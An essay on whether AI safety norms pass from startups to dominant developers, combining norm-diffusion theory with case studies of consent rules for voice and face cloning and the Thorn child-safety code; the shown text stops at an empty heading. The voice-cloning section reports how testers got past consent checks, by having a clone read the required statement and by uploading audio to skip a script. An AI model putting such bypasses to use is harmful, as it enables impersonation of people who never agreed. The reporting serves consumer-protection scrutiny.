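# Whether safety norms spread from small AI firms to large ones

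## What a safety norm is and how it might pass from small firms to large ones

A safety norm, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a shared expectation about what a responsible developer does or refuses to do, whether or not a law requires it. For example, a company should get a person's consent before cloning their voice, and a company training very capable models should publish a plan for the catastrophes those models might cause. Startups, industry consortia and civil-society groups have often been the first to state such rules, and some of the rules later appeared in the written policies of the largest AI companies. Large companies can come to adopt a rule in several ways, most of which do not involve a startup, so this sequence alone does not show that small firms influenced large ones.

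Eight rules provide a record on which to test the idea. Three concern synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI made or altered. They are consent before cloning a face or a voice, a refusal to produce sexual images of children or of people who did not agree to them, and the marking of AI-made media with provenance (information on where a piece of media came from and how someone made or changed it). The other five concern AI safety in general:

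- releasing a model in stages;
- a 2022 code of conduct for deploying language models;
- the frontier safety framework, a published plan that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it applies when it finds them;
- the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are not good enough;
- safety audits by independent outsiders.

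### Norms, laws, standards and marketing claims

Political scientists and lawyers define norms similarly. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". *Social Norms and Social Roles* (Sunstein, 1996) defines norms as attitudes of approval and disapproval about what people ought to do. Because both definitions involve an "ought", researchers can test for a norm by looking at how people respond when someone breaks it. Others disapprove, and the person who broke it usually offers an excuse. In Finnemore and Sikkink's example, American officials kept explaining why the United States still needed land mines in Korea, which they would not have had to do without a norm against land mines. In the same way, if an AI company skipped a safety report and then published its reasons,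 that would be evidence of a norm that companies should publish one. The test fails only for norms so well absorbed that nobody discusses them.

The same two authors insist on separating the existence of a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If the only evidence for a norm is that companies act a certain way, the norm cannot also explain why they act that way.

A law differs from a norm in that a court or regulator can punish a breach. The two often overlap because legislatures write existing norms into statutes, and statutes can also influence norms. In *Lawmakers as Norm Entrepreneurs*, Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim argue that law can produce social norms where none existed, though they also describe a way legal intervention can have undesirable effects. So when an expectation becomes common after a statute passes, the statute may be the reason.

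A technical standard specifies how to do something so that products from different makers work together. A file format for provenance data is a standard, while the expectation that an image generator should attach such data is a norm. A company can help write the format without ever attaching the data. A marketing claim, such as "Our voice tool is safe", describes one company's product to its buyers and commits nobody else to anything. It becomes part of a norm when the company argues that its competitors should do the same, or when outsiders start holding the company to its words. Small firms have a commercial reason to advertise their scruples, and many of their statements both promote the firm and urge others to follow. Such statements can still be part of a norm, but an announcement alone is poor evidence that one exists.

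### Four levels of adoption

Adoption of a safety norm can be split into four levels. Endorsement means a company signs or praises a rule. Policy means it has its own written rule. Practice means it is observed following the rule. Persistence means it keeps following the rule when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

Consent for voice cloning shows how endorsement, policy, practice and persistence differ. A chief executive who praises the idea at a conference has endorsed it. A company whose terms of service forbid cloning a stranger's voice has a policy. If outside testers upload a stranger's voice and the software blocks the cloning, the company has a practice. If the company keeps that check after a competitor drops its own and starts taking customers away, it has shown persistence.

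Researchers have long studied the gap between policy and practice in organisations. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan sharply distinguished an organisation's formal structure, which they called a blueprint for activities, from its day-to-day work. A published safety policy is part of the blueprint. The levels need not come in order, since engineers may follow a rule for years before anyone writes it down. Nobody can observe persistence, the fourth level, until a firm has to give something up to keep the rule, so for a young rule that level often has to stay blank.

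### Small at the time

Here, a small firm is a company that had far less money, computing power and market share than the leaders of its field when it first stated the norm. A dominant developer is one of the few companies with the most capable models or the widest reach at the time in question.

The dates matter because AI companies grow quickly. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2023 were small beside Google, but both have since become dominant developers. Sorting companies by their present size would put these two firms' early rules under "large" and miss some of the most important cases. The opposite error is to count a rule as having spread just because the firm that stated it grew. If OpenAI today follows a rule it stated in 2019, the rule has spread only if another dominant developer has adopted it too.

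Outside technology, too, small actors sometimes adopt a norm before large ones. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first states to give women the vote, and Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States and the United Kingdom followed ten to twenty years later.

### Norm entrepreneurs and the norm life cycle

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to make others accept a new norm. Sunstein's account of norm entrepreneurs starts from the gap between what people say in public and what they think in private. People choose an option for its own value and for its effects on their reputation and self-image. Norms change those effects, much as a tax or subsidy changes a price. People may therefore obey a norm they dislike for years, because the first to object suffers the consequences alone while everyone else benefits. A norm entrepreneur makes objecting easier by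 signalling commitment to change, building a coalition and reducing the penalty for defiance. Once enough people have revealed their dissent, the old norm can collapse quickly. Sunstein's examples are apartheid in South Africa and communism in Eastern Europe.

Field experiments on ordinary people fit parts of this account. In one that Sunstein describes, the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under windscreen wipers and arranged for some drivers to see a stranger pick up a fast-food bag and bin it. Almost none of the drivers who saw this and noticed the flyer threw it on the street, compared with more than a third of the control group. An experiment in Saudi Arabia bears more directly on hidden dissent. Yes! Magazine's *The Social Science Behind How Change Happens* (2019) reports that most young married men there privately favoured women working outside the home but believed that other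 men opposed it. Four months after researchers corrected this belief for a random subset, those men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs. Both experiments studied individuals, though, and in a company the board, legal department and shareholders also affect whether private opinions change its conduct.

Applied to AI, the account predicts that people inside the large developers should already favour the rule but be holding back because no competitor has moved. If a small firm adopts the rule first and survives, the rule should look commercially viable, and the large firms should follow quickly. If nobody inside the large firms wanted the rule beforehand, some other mechanism was at work. Sunstein also warns that an appeal can backfire because of who makes it: when Nancy Reagan told teenagers to say no to drugs, many of them may have found drugs more attractive.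 A safety rule that comes from a competitor has a similar handicap.

Finnemore and Sikkink described such processes as a life cycle with three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a norm. In the second, the norm cascade, other states adopt it mainly because many already have, and because they want legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the third, internalisation, professional training and habit make the norm so ordinary that nobody debates it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

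The best numbers come from women's suffrage. Twenty countries adopted it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, about one every four years. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, more than two a year. Until 1930, countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from a suffrage movement at home, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure. From this and similar cases, Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely tips before one-third of all countries have adopted it. They acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and cannot predict when it will.

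The one-third estimate carries over badly to AI companies. There were about sixty states in 1930, but there are at most ten dominant AI developers, and two or three companies are barely a tipping point. The idea of a critical state, one whose absence compromises the purpose of the norm, is more useful. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. By the same reasoning, a company with no voice product is not critical to a rule about voice cloning. Every leading developer is critical to a pause commitment, since one holdout can build what the rest have agreed not to build. This account still does not require unanimity, since the norm against land mines cascaded even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

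If AI norms cascade as suffrage did, early adopters should act under visible pressure from scandal, customers or staff, and late adopters should act without it. A norm's content should also affect how well it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report the view that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. A rule against sexual images of children fits that description closely, but a pause commitment fits it poorly because the harms it guards against have not happened and experts dispute the steps that would lead to them. The same article records an objection from Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, that they alone attracted such a prohibition even though he saw nothing uniquely terrible about them.

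### Why organisations grow alike

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983 and later reprinted, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same line of work end up looking so similar. They named three processes. Under coercive pressure, organisations change because someone with power over them insists. Under mimetic pressure, they copy others because they are unsure what works. Under normative pressure, they converge because their professional staff share standards.

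All three can act on one organisation at once. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the case of WNET, a New York public television station that depended on government money. Budget cuts pushed it to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants, who recommended the same few organisational models to all their clients, advised a more top-down structure. Employees moving between companies also make structures converge. The station came to resemble other broadcasters.

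In theory, the three mechanisms predict different patterns of adoption in AI. If coercion drives adoption, large developers should adopt a rule when a government, an investor or a major customer demands it, and what small firms did beforehand should make little difference. If imitation drives it, adoption should be quickest where nobody knows what good practice looks like. If professional standards drive it, a rule should spread as safety researchers move from one employer to the next.

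Applying the theory to AI firms raises two difficulties. The first is competition. *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture by Powell (2023), restates the theory as follows. Where competition and selection on performance are intense, organisations grow alike for that reason alone, and the three pressures matter where they are less intense. Competition among AI developers is fierce, so a costly safety rule might lose to market selection before imitation or professional opinion could do much to spread it. The second difficulty is direction. Powell asks when organisations look up at others and when they look across at their peers. For a norm to pass from small firms to large ones, the leaders must look down at smaller firms, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect that they will.

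### Fringe players, central players and gatekeepers

However, large firms may have reason to copy smaller ones. A 1991 history of US radio broadcasting by Leblebici and colleagues describes how new practices began with players at the fringe of the industry, who had less to lose from breaking with convention. The leading broadcasters adopted these practices later, when competition pushed them to. On this view, an AI safety norm should begin with companies that have little invested in existing practices and reach the leaders once they lose business by ignoring it.

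Change can also begin at the centre, so the radio history does not settle the matter. In *Institutional entrepreneurship in mature fields*, Greenwood and Suddaby (2006) studied the five biggest accounting firms and found that these elite firms introduced a new organisational form themselves. Accounting was a mature field, while AI is a young one in which the line between fringe and centre moves every year or two, so neither history applies fully to AI. But the accounting case shows that a claim that a norm began at a small firm needs proof. A startup may have been the first to publish a rule that a large company was already drafting.

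A safety norm may pass from small firms to large ones through a third party. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who studied human rights and disarmament campaigns, argued that a few central organisations act as gatekeepers, whose support decides whether a cause raised by a small group gets wide attention. Professional bodies can play a similar part in business. *Theorizing Change* (Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings, 2002) found that professional associations help to make change legitimate by endorsing local innovations and by "theorization", which means describing a failing in general terms and tying it to a solution. In AI, the gatekeepers might include industry consortia, large research institutes and government safety bodies. If the gatekeeper theory is right, a small firm's rule should spread only if such a body takes it up, even if the rule is good.

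### Ten firms and one changed threshold

The theories so far concern why a company might adopt a norm. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, asked what happens when many such decisions depend on one another. Each person in the model has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot among a hundred people, but the model applies to any yes-or-no choice whose net benefit depends on how many others choose the same, including whether to sign up to a safety norm.

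Suppose ten AI firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a firm's threshold is the number of other firms that must adopt a rule before it will. The firm with threshold 0 adopts the rule first. That is enough for the firm with threshold 1 to adopt it, then the firm with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have adopted it. If N(t) firms have adopted the rule by round t, then N(t+1) is the number of firms whose thresholds are no greater than N(t), and the process stops when N(t+1) equals N(t).

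If the second firm's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other nine firms' thresholds stay the same, the first firm still adopts the norm. Every other firm now needs at least two adopters before it will adopt, so none of them does.

| Thresholds of the ten firms | Average threshold | Firms that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
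| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 5 |

The industries in the three rows are almost identical, but a journalist would describe the top row as a responsible industry and the second as one idealistic startup and nine cynical large firms. Granovetter criticizes newspaper accounts of riots for the same kind of mistake, and warns that it is risky to infer people's dispositions from collective outcomes. The warning also applies to AI. If a small firm's rule fails to spread, that is weak evidence that the large firms were hostile to it, and if a rule spreads everywhere, that is weak evidence that everyone believed in it.

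Government pressure can set off voluntary adoption. In the second row, the norm is stuck at one adopter. Suppose a regulator forces one of the two firms with threshold 2 to comply. There are now two adopters, so the other firm with threshold 2 joins, then the firm with threshold 3, and so on until all ten firms have adopted. The government imposed the norm on one firm, and it then spread to eight others that nobody compelled. A count of voluntary adopters would leave out the forced adoption that caused those eight to join.

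The extreme sensitivity comes partly from assuming that firms follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective outcome less sensitive to such changes, and so more predictable. Companies sometimes adopt a rule for private reasons, such as an embarrassment or a change of leadership, and one such adoption can fill a gap between thresholds.

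Granovetter's simple version doesn't let adopters quit. Allowing them to quit gives a crude model of how norms decay. If all ten firms in the top row have adopted and the original firm then quits for good, the firm with threshold 9 sees only eight other adopters where it needs nine, so it drops out. That leaves the firm with threshold 8 one short, and so on until no adopters are left. If the firm with threshold 9 quits first instead, no other firm follows. Losing an early adopter is therefore much more dangerous to the norm than losing a late one, at least when companies keep watching each other after they adopt.

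Theories explain less about how norms decay than about how they spread. Powell said one shortcoming of the 1983 paper was that it had no equivalent theory of how practices stop being institutions. Sunstein's account supplies part of one, since a norm is fragile for as long as people support it in public but doubt it in private. This suggests that AI companies will keep rules they adopted for appearance's sake while the rules are little burden, and will drop them quickly once a respected company does so without much criticism.

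### Rival explanations

Suppose a small firm states a rule, and a dominant developer writes the same rule into its policy two years later. The small firm's influence is one possible explanation, but there are at least five others.

The simplest explanation for a shared norm is that each firm invented it independently, because some problems are obvious enough that any competent team would reach the same answer. If this happened, the two texts should differ in wording and structure, and the large company's internal drafts may predate the small firm's announcement. Shared quirks would be evidence against this explanation, because two companies might both decide to test for dangerous capabilities but are unlikely to choose the same unusual term or arbitrary cut-off independently.

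A common cause is harder to rule out. A scandal, a lawsuit or a jump in what models can do may push both firms towards the same rule, with the small firm reacting first. Timing can help show whether the small firm influenced the large one. If the small firm's rule had been public for two years without effect, and five large companies adopted it in the month after a scandal, the scandal is the better explanation. Adoption by companies that had no contact with the small firm also suggests a common cause.

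When government pressure leads large companies to adopt a rule, the adoptions cluster around a bill, a hearing or a summit, the companies' policies use the government's vocabulary, and the rule may apply only in countries whose governments asked for it. A company that drops the rule when the pressure lifts shows that it adopted the rule because of that pressure. But officials may have taken the idea from a small firm. If a law's drafting history cites a startup's policy, then the startup did influence the large companies, through the government.

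Staff moving between firms is only partly a competing explanation for the spread of a norm from small firms to large ones. When someone who wrote a startup's policy takes a job at a large developer and writes a similar policy there, the norm has still spread. But the move casts doubt on the idea that the large company was impressed by the startup's example or feared looking worse by comparison. Employment histories and the names on policy documents can usually show whether such a move took place.

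The last possibility is that the small firm where the norm began became large itself. Counting only the other dominant developers excludes this case and requires little evidence.

Schneiberg and Clemens surveyed research designs for telling one mechanism of institutional influence from another, and they urged scholars to look beyond adoption and diffusion to the contested processes behind them. Adoption dates are therefore only a starting point. The suffrage researchers could compare dozens of countries before and after 1930, but eight norms and a handful of dominant developers are too few for statistics, so the work has to rely on documents, who cited whom, and what else was happening that month. A company's own account of its motives deserves some caution, since few companies would attribute a change to legal pressure, such as a subpoena, if they could attribute it to their principles.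 An acknowledgement of a smaller competitor is stronger evidence, because a company gains little by making one.

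## Consent before cloning a face or a voice

Two startups, Synthesia and Respeecher, were among the first companies to promise that they would synthesise a real person's face or voice only with that person's consent. Synthesia, which started in London in 2017, sells videos in which an AI avatar reads out a customer's script. According to Synthesia's *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* (2024), the company creates an avatar only with the person's explicit consent. Before making a custom avatar, it runs an identity check, much like a bank's check on a new customer, to confirm that the person asking is the person in the footage. Respeecher, a Ukrainian voice-cloning company, had a similar rule for the voices of actors and private individuals but allowed some uses of historical figures' voices that were not meant to deceive.

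Synthesia is open about its commercial reasons for requiring consent. It sells subscriptions to businesses, so it depends on their trust, and it contrasts itself with companies funded by advertising. A consent rule probably cost it much less than it would have cost a free app whose users want to put celebrities into silly videos.

Other startups had doubts about the rule. In *Ethics and Synthetic Media* (2021), the deepfake company Metaphysic agreed that a fake made without consent can devastate its subject. But it argued that a blanket ban on such videos would harm satire, and it asked who would decide which people count as public figures. Metaphysic also started and sponsored Synthetic Futures, a discussion group for the industry. Its members included Synthesia, Respeecher, the app maker Wombo and well-known deepfake artists. The face-swapping app Reface joined in September 2021, according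 to Reface's *You will be able to produce the Avengers on your smartphone*.

Synthetic Futures offered online discussion, action groups and virtual events. Reface's announcement of its membership, *Synthetic Futures Launches to Promote Positive Uses of Synthetic Media*, mentions sharing ideas and building trust but contains no rule on consent. The group would have struggled to agree on a strict rule because it had members whose users made millions of synthetic videos a day.

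### The D-ID pledge

D-ID, an Israeli startup that animates faces in still photographs, addressed the whole industry. On 29 October 2021 it published a pledge and called on other companies to adopt it. D-ID (2021) promised, among other things, to:

- put benefit to society ahead of the priorities of customers and investors;
- write "ethical use" clauses into its terms, so that it could suspend customers who broke them;
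- help build an industry-wide system for tracing synthetic media, and try to make its own output recognisable as synthetic in the meantime;
- refuse to knowingly license its platform to political parties, or to work with pornography publishers, terrorist organisations or arms makers;
- audit random samples of the material that customers put in and got out, where the law and the technology allowed;
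- require customers to hold the rights to the images, audio and video they used;
- do its best to secure performers' consent and fair pay.

The pledge's consent terms directly protect only actors whom the audience sees or hears and performers behind the scenes whose movements drive an animated face. A stranger whose photograph a customer uploads is protected only indirectly, through the clause on rights to source material. That clause can fail because a photographer may own the rights to a portrait whose subject never consented to its use with D-ID.

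In *How We Got To Our Ethics Pledge*, an essay for Synthetic Futures, D-ID calls consent relatively straightforward for voice cloning but less so for faces. One of the company's early successes was Deep Nostalgia, a feature of the genealogy site MyHeritage that animated photographs of dead relatives. The dead cannot consent, but D-ID decided that the good of connecting people with their families outweighed this problem. D-ID also admits in the essay that a startup under pressure to grow fast finds it unnatural to put any obstacle in its own way.

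No dominant developer is known to have adopted the pledge itself, and D-ID has since changed it. The January 2024 version, *Pledge for the ethical use of synthetic media*, adds that customers should obtain "the necessary third-party consent if so required". This extends consent beyond performers but leaves open who can require it. Within about two years of asking the industry to follow its rules, D-ID also dropped its refusals to deal with political parties and arms makers, two of the rules most likely to lose it customers. In their place, it undertakes to keep its services away from fake news and from organisations under sanctions.

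### The Partnership on AI's framework

Startups had a better route to large developers through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics, media organisations and civil-society groups. The Partnership is a gatekeeper in Carpenter's sense, but it is not wholly separate from the large developers. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards.

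In February 2023 the Partnership published a framework for making and sharing synthetic media. According to Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, staff spent about a year on it, with input from more than a hundred contributors, and refined it with over fifty organisations, including synthetic media startups, social media platforms, newsrooms and human rights groups. The framework also built on four years of earlier work by the Partnership, so D-ID's pledge cannot have prompted the Partnership's interest in the subject, although drafting seems to have begun only after the pledge appeared.

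Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch. Three were the startups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. The others were OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the dating app Bumble, the broadcasters BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, and the human rights group WITNESS. Meta and Microsoft joined on 14 June 2023, as Axios' *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* reported. Google was not among the launch partners or the companies announced in June.

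*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (Partnership on AI, 2023) gives separate advice to "builders", who make the tools; "creators", who use them; and "distributors", who publish the results. Its numbered recommendations mention consent twice. Creators should be open about how they got informed consent from the people they depict, except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work. Distributors that choose what they publish, such as broadcasters, should ensure that both the creator and the people depicted have consented. The section for builders covers watermarks, research and a published policy on acceptable use, but not consent.

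That gap matters for the question of influence because OpenAI could sign the framework without accepting any duty, as a maker of tools, to check that a cloned person had agreed. The consent recommendation for distributors also does not cover social media platforms, which mostly host other people's videos. Synthesia's rule was much stricter than the framework it helped to launch.

| Rule | Whose consent | Who has to see to it |
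|---|---|---|
| Synthesia's avatar rule | Anyone whose avatar it makes | Synthesia, with an identity check |
| D-ID's pledge, 2021 | Performers | D-ID, which promised its best efforts |
| Partnership on AI framework, 2023 | People depicted, with exceptions for creators of art and satire | Creators, and publishers that select their content |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine preview, 2024 | The original speaker | OpenAI's testing partners |

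The framework had no enforcement either. The Partnership ruled out auditing or certifying anyone, and asked supporters to join its discussions and contribute one case study a year. Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review at the launch that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". Companies outside the agreement, such as the image-generation startup Stability AI, could continue as before.

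The first eleven case studies appeared in March 2024, one from each launch partner and one from Partnership on AI itself. The Partnership's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) lists three that focus on consent, by D-ID, WITNESS and the Partnership. OpenAI, the only leading model developer in the group, wrote about labelling images from its DALL·E generator rather than consent.

D-ID's case was about videos that recreated dead victims of domestic violence. The makers asked the victims' close families for consent and let them help write the scripts. This set a higher standard for depicting the dead than Deep Nostalgia, for which D-ID had relied on the product's social good. WITNESS described a similar approach to a deepfake of the murdered Mexican journalist Javier Valdez, and suggested amending the framework to encourage consent whenever a real person's likeness is involved. It did not want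 consent to be mandatory, because consent is sometimes impossible to get or irrelevant.

Drawing on these cases, the Partnership advised creators to seek consent when they depict real people, and to approach relatives or an estate when the person cannot answer. It listed guidance on depicting the dead among the likely changes to the framework. A small firm's practice clearly fed into a text that large companies had endorsed, but the firm contributed advice to film-makers and campaigners. The Partnership conceded that companies often promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation. It could enforce only the duty to write a case study.

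### Voice Engine, Sora 2 and the other large developers

OpenAI already had a voice-cloning model when it signed the framework. Voice Engine, which it developed in late 2022, can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how slowly the company released it. ChatGPT's voice mode of September 2023 and a developer service two months later offered only preset voices, made with professional actors. In March 2024 OpenAI let a small group of partners create custom voices. The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit approval and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not impersonate anyone without consent.

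OpenAI later built consent into the software. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices. OpenAI's *Text to speech* asks for two recordings, one of the voice actor reading a set consent phrase and one sample to copy. Newer OpenAI documentation still asks for a consent recording when a customer clones a voice from audio, but not when the customer describes a voice in words. This is modest evidence that the consent norm persisted, since OpenAI kept the check as it widened access, while competitors were selling clones to anyone who ticked a box.

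OpenAI was less careful with video. Sora 2, the video generator it released with a social app on 30 September 2025, had an opt-in rule for living people. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves, chose who could use their likeness, and could withdraw permission later. OpenAI exempted historical figures from this rule, so users soon made videos of dead celebrities and public figures. After the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. complained about disrespectful videos, OpenAI paused depictions of him in mid-October and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask for the same. D-ID had also made an exception for the dead, but Deep Nostalgia was a tool for people's own family photographs, whereas Sora let users make videos of dead people they had no connection to.

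The opt-in rule also failed to protect living people. Videos with the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston appeared although he had never opted in, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union. On 20 October 2025, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had a written consent rule from the first day, but within three weeks performers and heirs had forced it to close gaps in that rule.

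Startups did not clearly lead the way. When Microsoft made its Custom Neural Voice service generally available in February 2021, eight months before D-ID's pledge, it admitted only approved customers and required them to have the voice actor's explicit permission. Its newer personal voice service also has a consent step, in which the developer submits a recording of the speaker's agreement, according to Microsoft's instructions.

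The other large developers vary more. Google's cloud service has also asked for a spoken consent statement before it creates an instant custom voice. YouTube, which Google owns, instead uses software that looks for existing fakes of participating creators. According to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026), YouTube has now added voice matching to make that software more accurate. The software helps people find fakes of themselves but does not stop anyone from making them.

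Meta withheld its Voicebox speech model in 2023 because of the risk of misuse, and the terms for its Llama models forbid impersonating someone without consent or a legal right. But in August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots on Meta's apps that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift and other celebrities without permission. A Meta employee had made at least three of them. xAI's usage policy prohibits users from violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity, which leaves users responsible for getting consent. In January 2026 a scandal over sexual images showed that xAI's chatbot Grok would alter photographs of strangers on request.

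### Tests of the small firms

The consent rule does not seem to be standard among voice startups. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, used existing audio of a staff member to try to clone the person's voice with products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

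Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that they asked the tester only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming a legal right to clone the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI also made cloning harder, but the testers found ways around both. Six companies are a small sample, and Consumer Reports picked them to show a range of approaches. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes another limitation, that some companies never answered Consumer Reports' questions. The sample also left out Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher, so the test shows how far the rule had spread among small firms but not whether its originators kept to it.

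Besides screening customers, ElevenLabs blocked clones of hundreds of public figures with a system it called No-Go Voice, according to Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'*. A blocklist of politicians and celebrities doesn't protect the Consumer Reports employee or anyone else who is not famous. ElevenLabs was using the term by early 2024, and in March of that year OpenAI wrote that any wide release of voice cloning should come with a "no-go voice list". The similar wording is a small clue that ElevenLabs may have influenced OpenAI.

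An earlier test shows why even a spoken consent statement gives limited protection. In May 2024, researchers tried to clone politicians' voices with several tools. Three of them, including Descript's, accepted only a recording of a specific statement. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that the researchers got around this by cloning the voice with a less strict product and having the clone read the statement. One careless company can therefore undermine the checks of all the others. The consent phrases that OpenAI and Microsoft ask for are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, unless the software can tell a live speaker from a synthetic voice.

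Speechify had changed little by July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to act against it. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes tests of the product by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Speechify now displayed a script for the speaker to read, but the software accepted any words, and users could skip the script by uploading a file before ticking the box. The students cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the message of a fake robocall from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The complaint was written to persuade prosecutors, but anyone with a subscription could repeat the tests.

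The same complaint mentions that Speechify offers licensed voices of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. So the company obtains consent from celebrities, who can sell their voices and have lawyers to defend them, but for everyone else it takes the customer's word that the speaker has consented. If the company believed in the norm, it would apply it the same way to all speakers, famous or not.

### Startups, performers and the law

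The startups deserve some credit. They promised early to get consent, Synthesia backed its promise with a working check, and three of them helped launch a framework that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft then endorsed. Of the ways a small firm's rule might reach a dominant developer, the gatekeeper route fits best. But the framework had no consent provisions for toolmakers, so it can hardly explain why OpenAI and Microsoft added consent recordings to their tools. Microsoft was already requiring permission before the framework existed.

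Microsoft and the startups more likely drew on a common source. Long before AI, performers had contracts that governed the use of their image, and many American states recognised a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name and likeness. In its pledge, D-ID promised to respect actors' consent "in line with existing industry standards and expectations". The startups were applying a rule from the entertainment business to a new technology, and Microsoft's lawyers could have done the same without knowing about the startups.

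Much of the enforcement also came from performers. The 2023 SAG-AFTRA strike won consent and payment rules for digital replicas, though these bound film studios, not AI developers. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to lend the company her voice, complained of the resemblance. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. Three weeks later, in its account of Voice Engine, OpenAI emphasized how carefully it had chosen its actors. It tightened Sora 2's safeguards within days of complaints from Cranston, his union and the King estate, a faster and more visible effect than any startup's example had.

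Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices against AI imitation, became law only days before OpenAI previewed custom voices in March 2024. OpenAI had already held the model back for more than a year, so the Act cannot have caused that caution, although OpenAI could see such laws coming. Litigation may matter more for companies that had taken no such care. Two voice actors sued Lovo, one of the four tick-box companies, in 2024, and a New York judge let part of their case proceed in 2025.

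Legal protection is still uneven. According to The AI Downside's *If AI Clones Your Face or Voice, What Can You Actually Do?* (2026), a blog post and therefore a weak source, eight American states have laws on digital replicas, and ordinary people have far weaker practical remedies than celebrities. In Britain, more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, asked the prime minister in August 2026 to make a person's voice a protected right, as reported in The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) urged the FTC to finish a rule against impersonating individuals, and state attorneys general to investigate the voice-cloning companies.

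## Sexual images of children and of people who did not consent

Startups wrote consent rules for faces and voices in their own products, but a non-profit wrote the main code on sexual images of children. Thorn, which builds software to detect child sexual abuse material, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, released their Safety by Design principles on 23 April 2024. The largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed that day. So did four smaller companies: Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models; Metaphysic; the French developer Mistral AI; and Stability AI. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, joined in July.

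Several small firms contributed to Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the longer paper behind the code, including Civitai, Metaphysic, Stability AI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Amazon's cloud division and, according to Thorn (2024), Anthropic also contributed. Large and small firms endorsed the code together, so the small firms could not have influenced the large ones by endorsing it first.

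The ban on such images is also much older than the code. Criminal law in the United States is so strict that developers may not create the material even to test their own safeguards. And OpenAI had already filtered sexual images out of the training data for its DALL·E 2 image generator in 2022. The code's contribution was a list of what a developer has to do about the problem, in three stages that Thorn calls develop, deploy and maintain:

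- **Training.** Remove abuse material from the training data and report it. Deal with the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content, since a model can combine the two into something it never saw. Stress-test the model as far as the law allows, and make its output recognisable as AI-made.
- **Release.** Assess a model before hosting it, combat abusive requests and output, give users a way to report abuse, and document the child-safety measures.
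- **Maintenance.** Remove models and services built for abuse from platforms and search results, including "nudify" tools used on pictures of children. Keep detecting abuse material and researching new risks.

The code covers only children. Meta also hedged its endorsement, saying the principles were "to be applied as appropriate" (Meta, 2024). Still, the code has had some reach beyond its signatories. The video-generation company Runway is not listed as a signatory, but McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, calls the principles an industry standard and says Runway's approach closely matches them.

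### What the signatories reported

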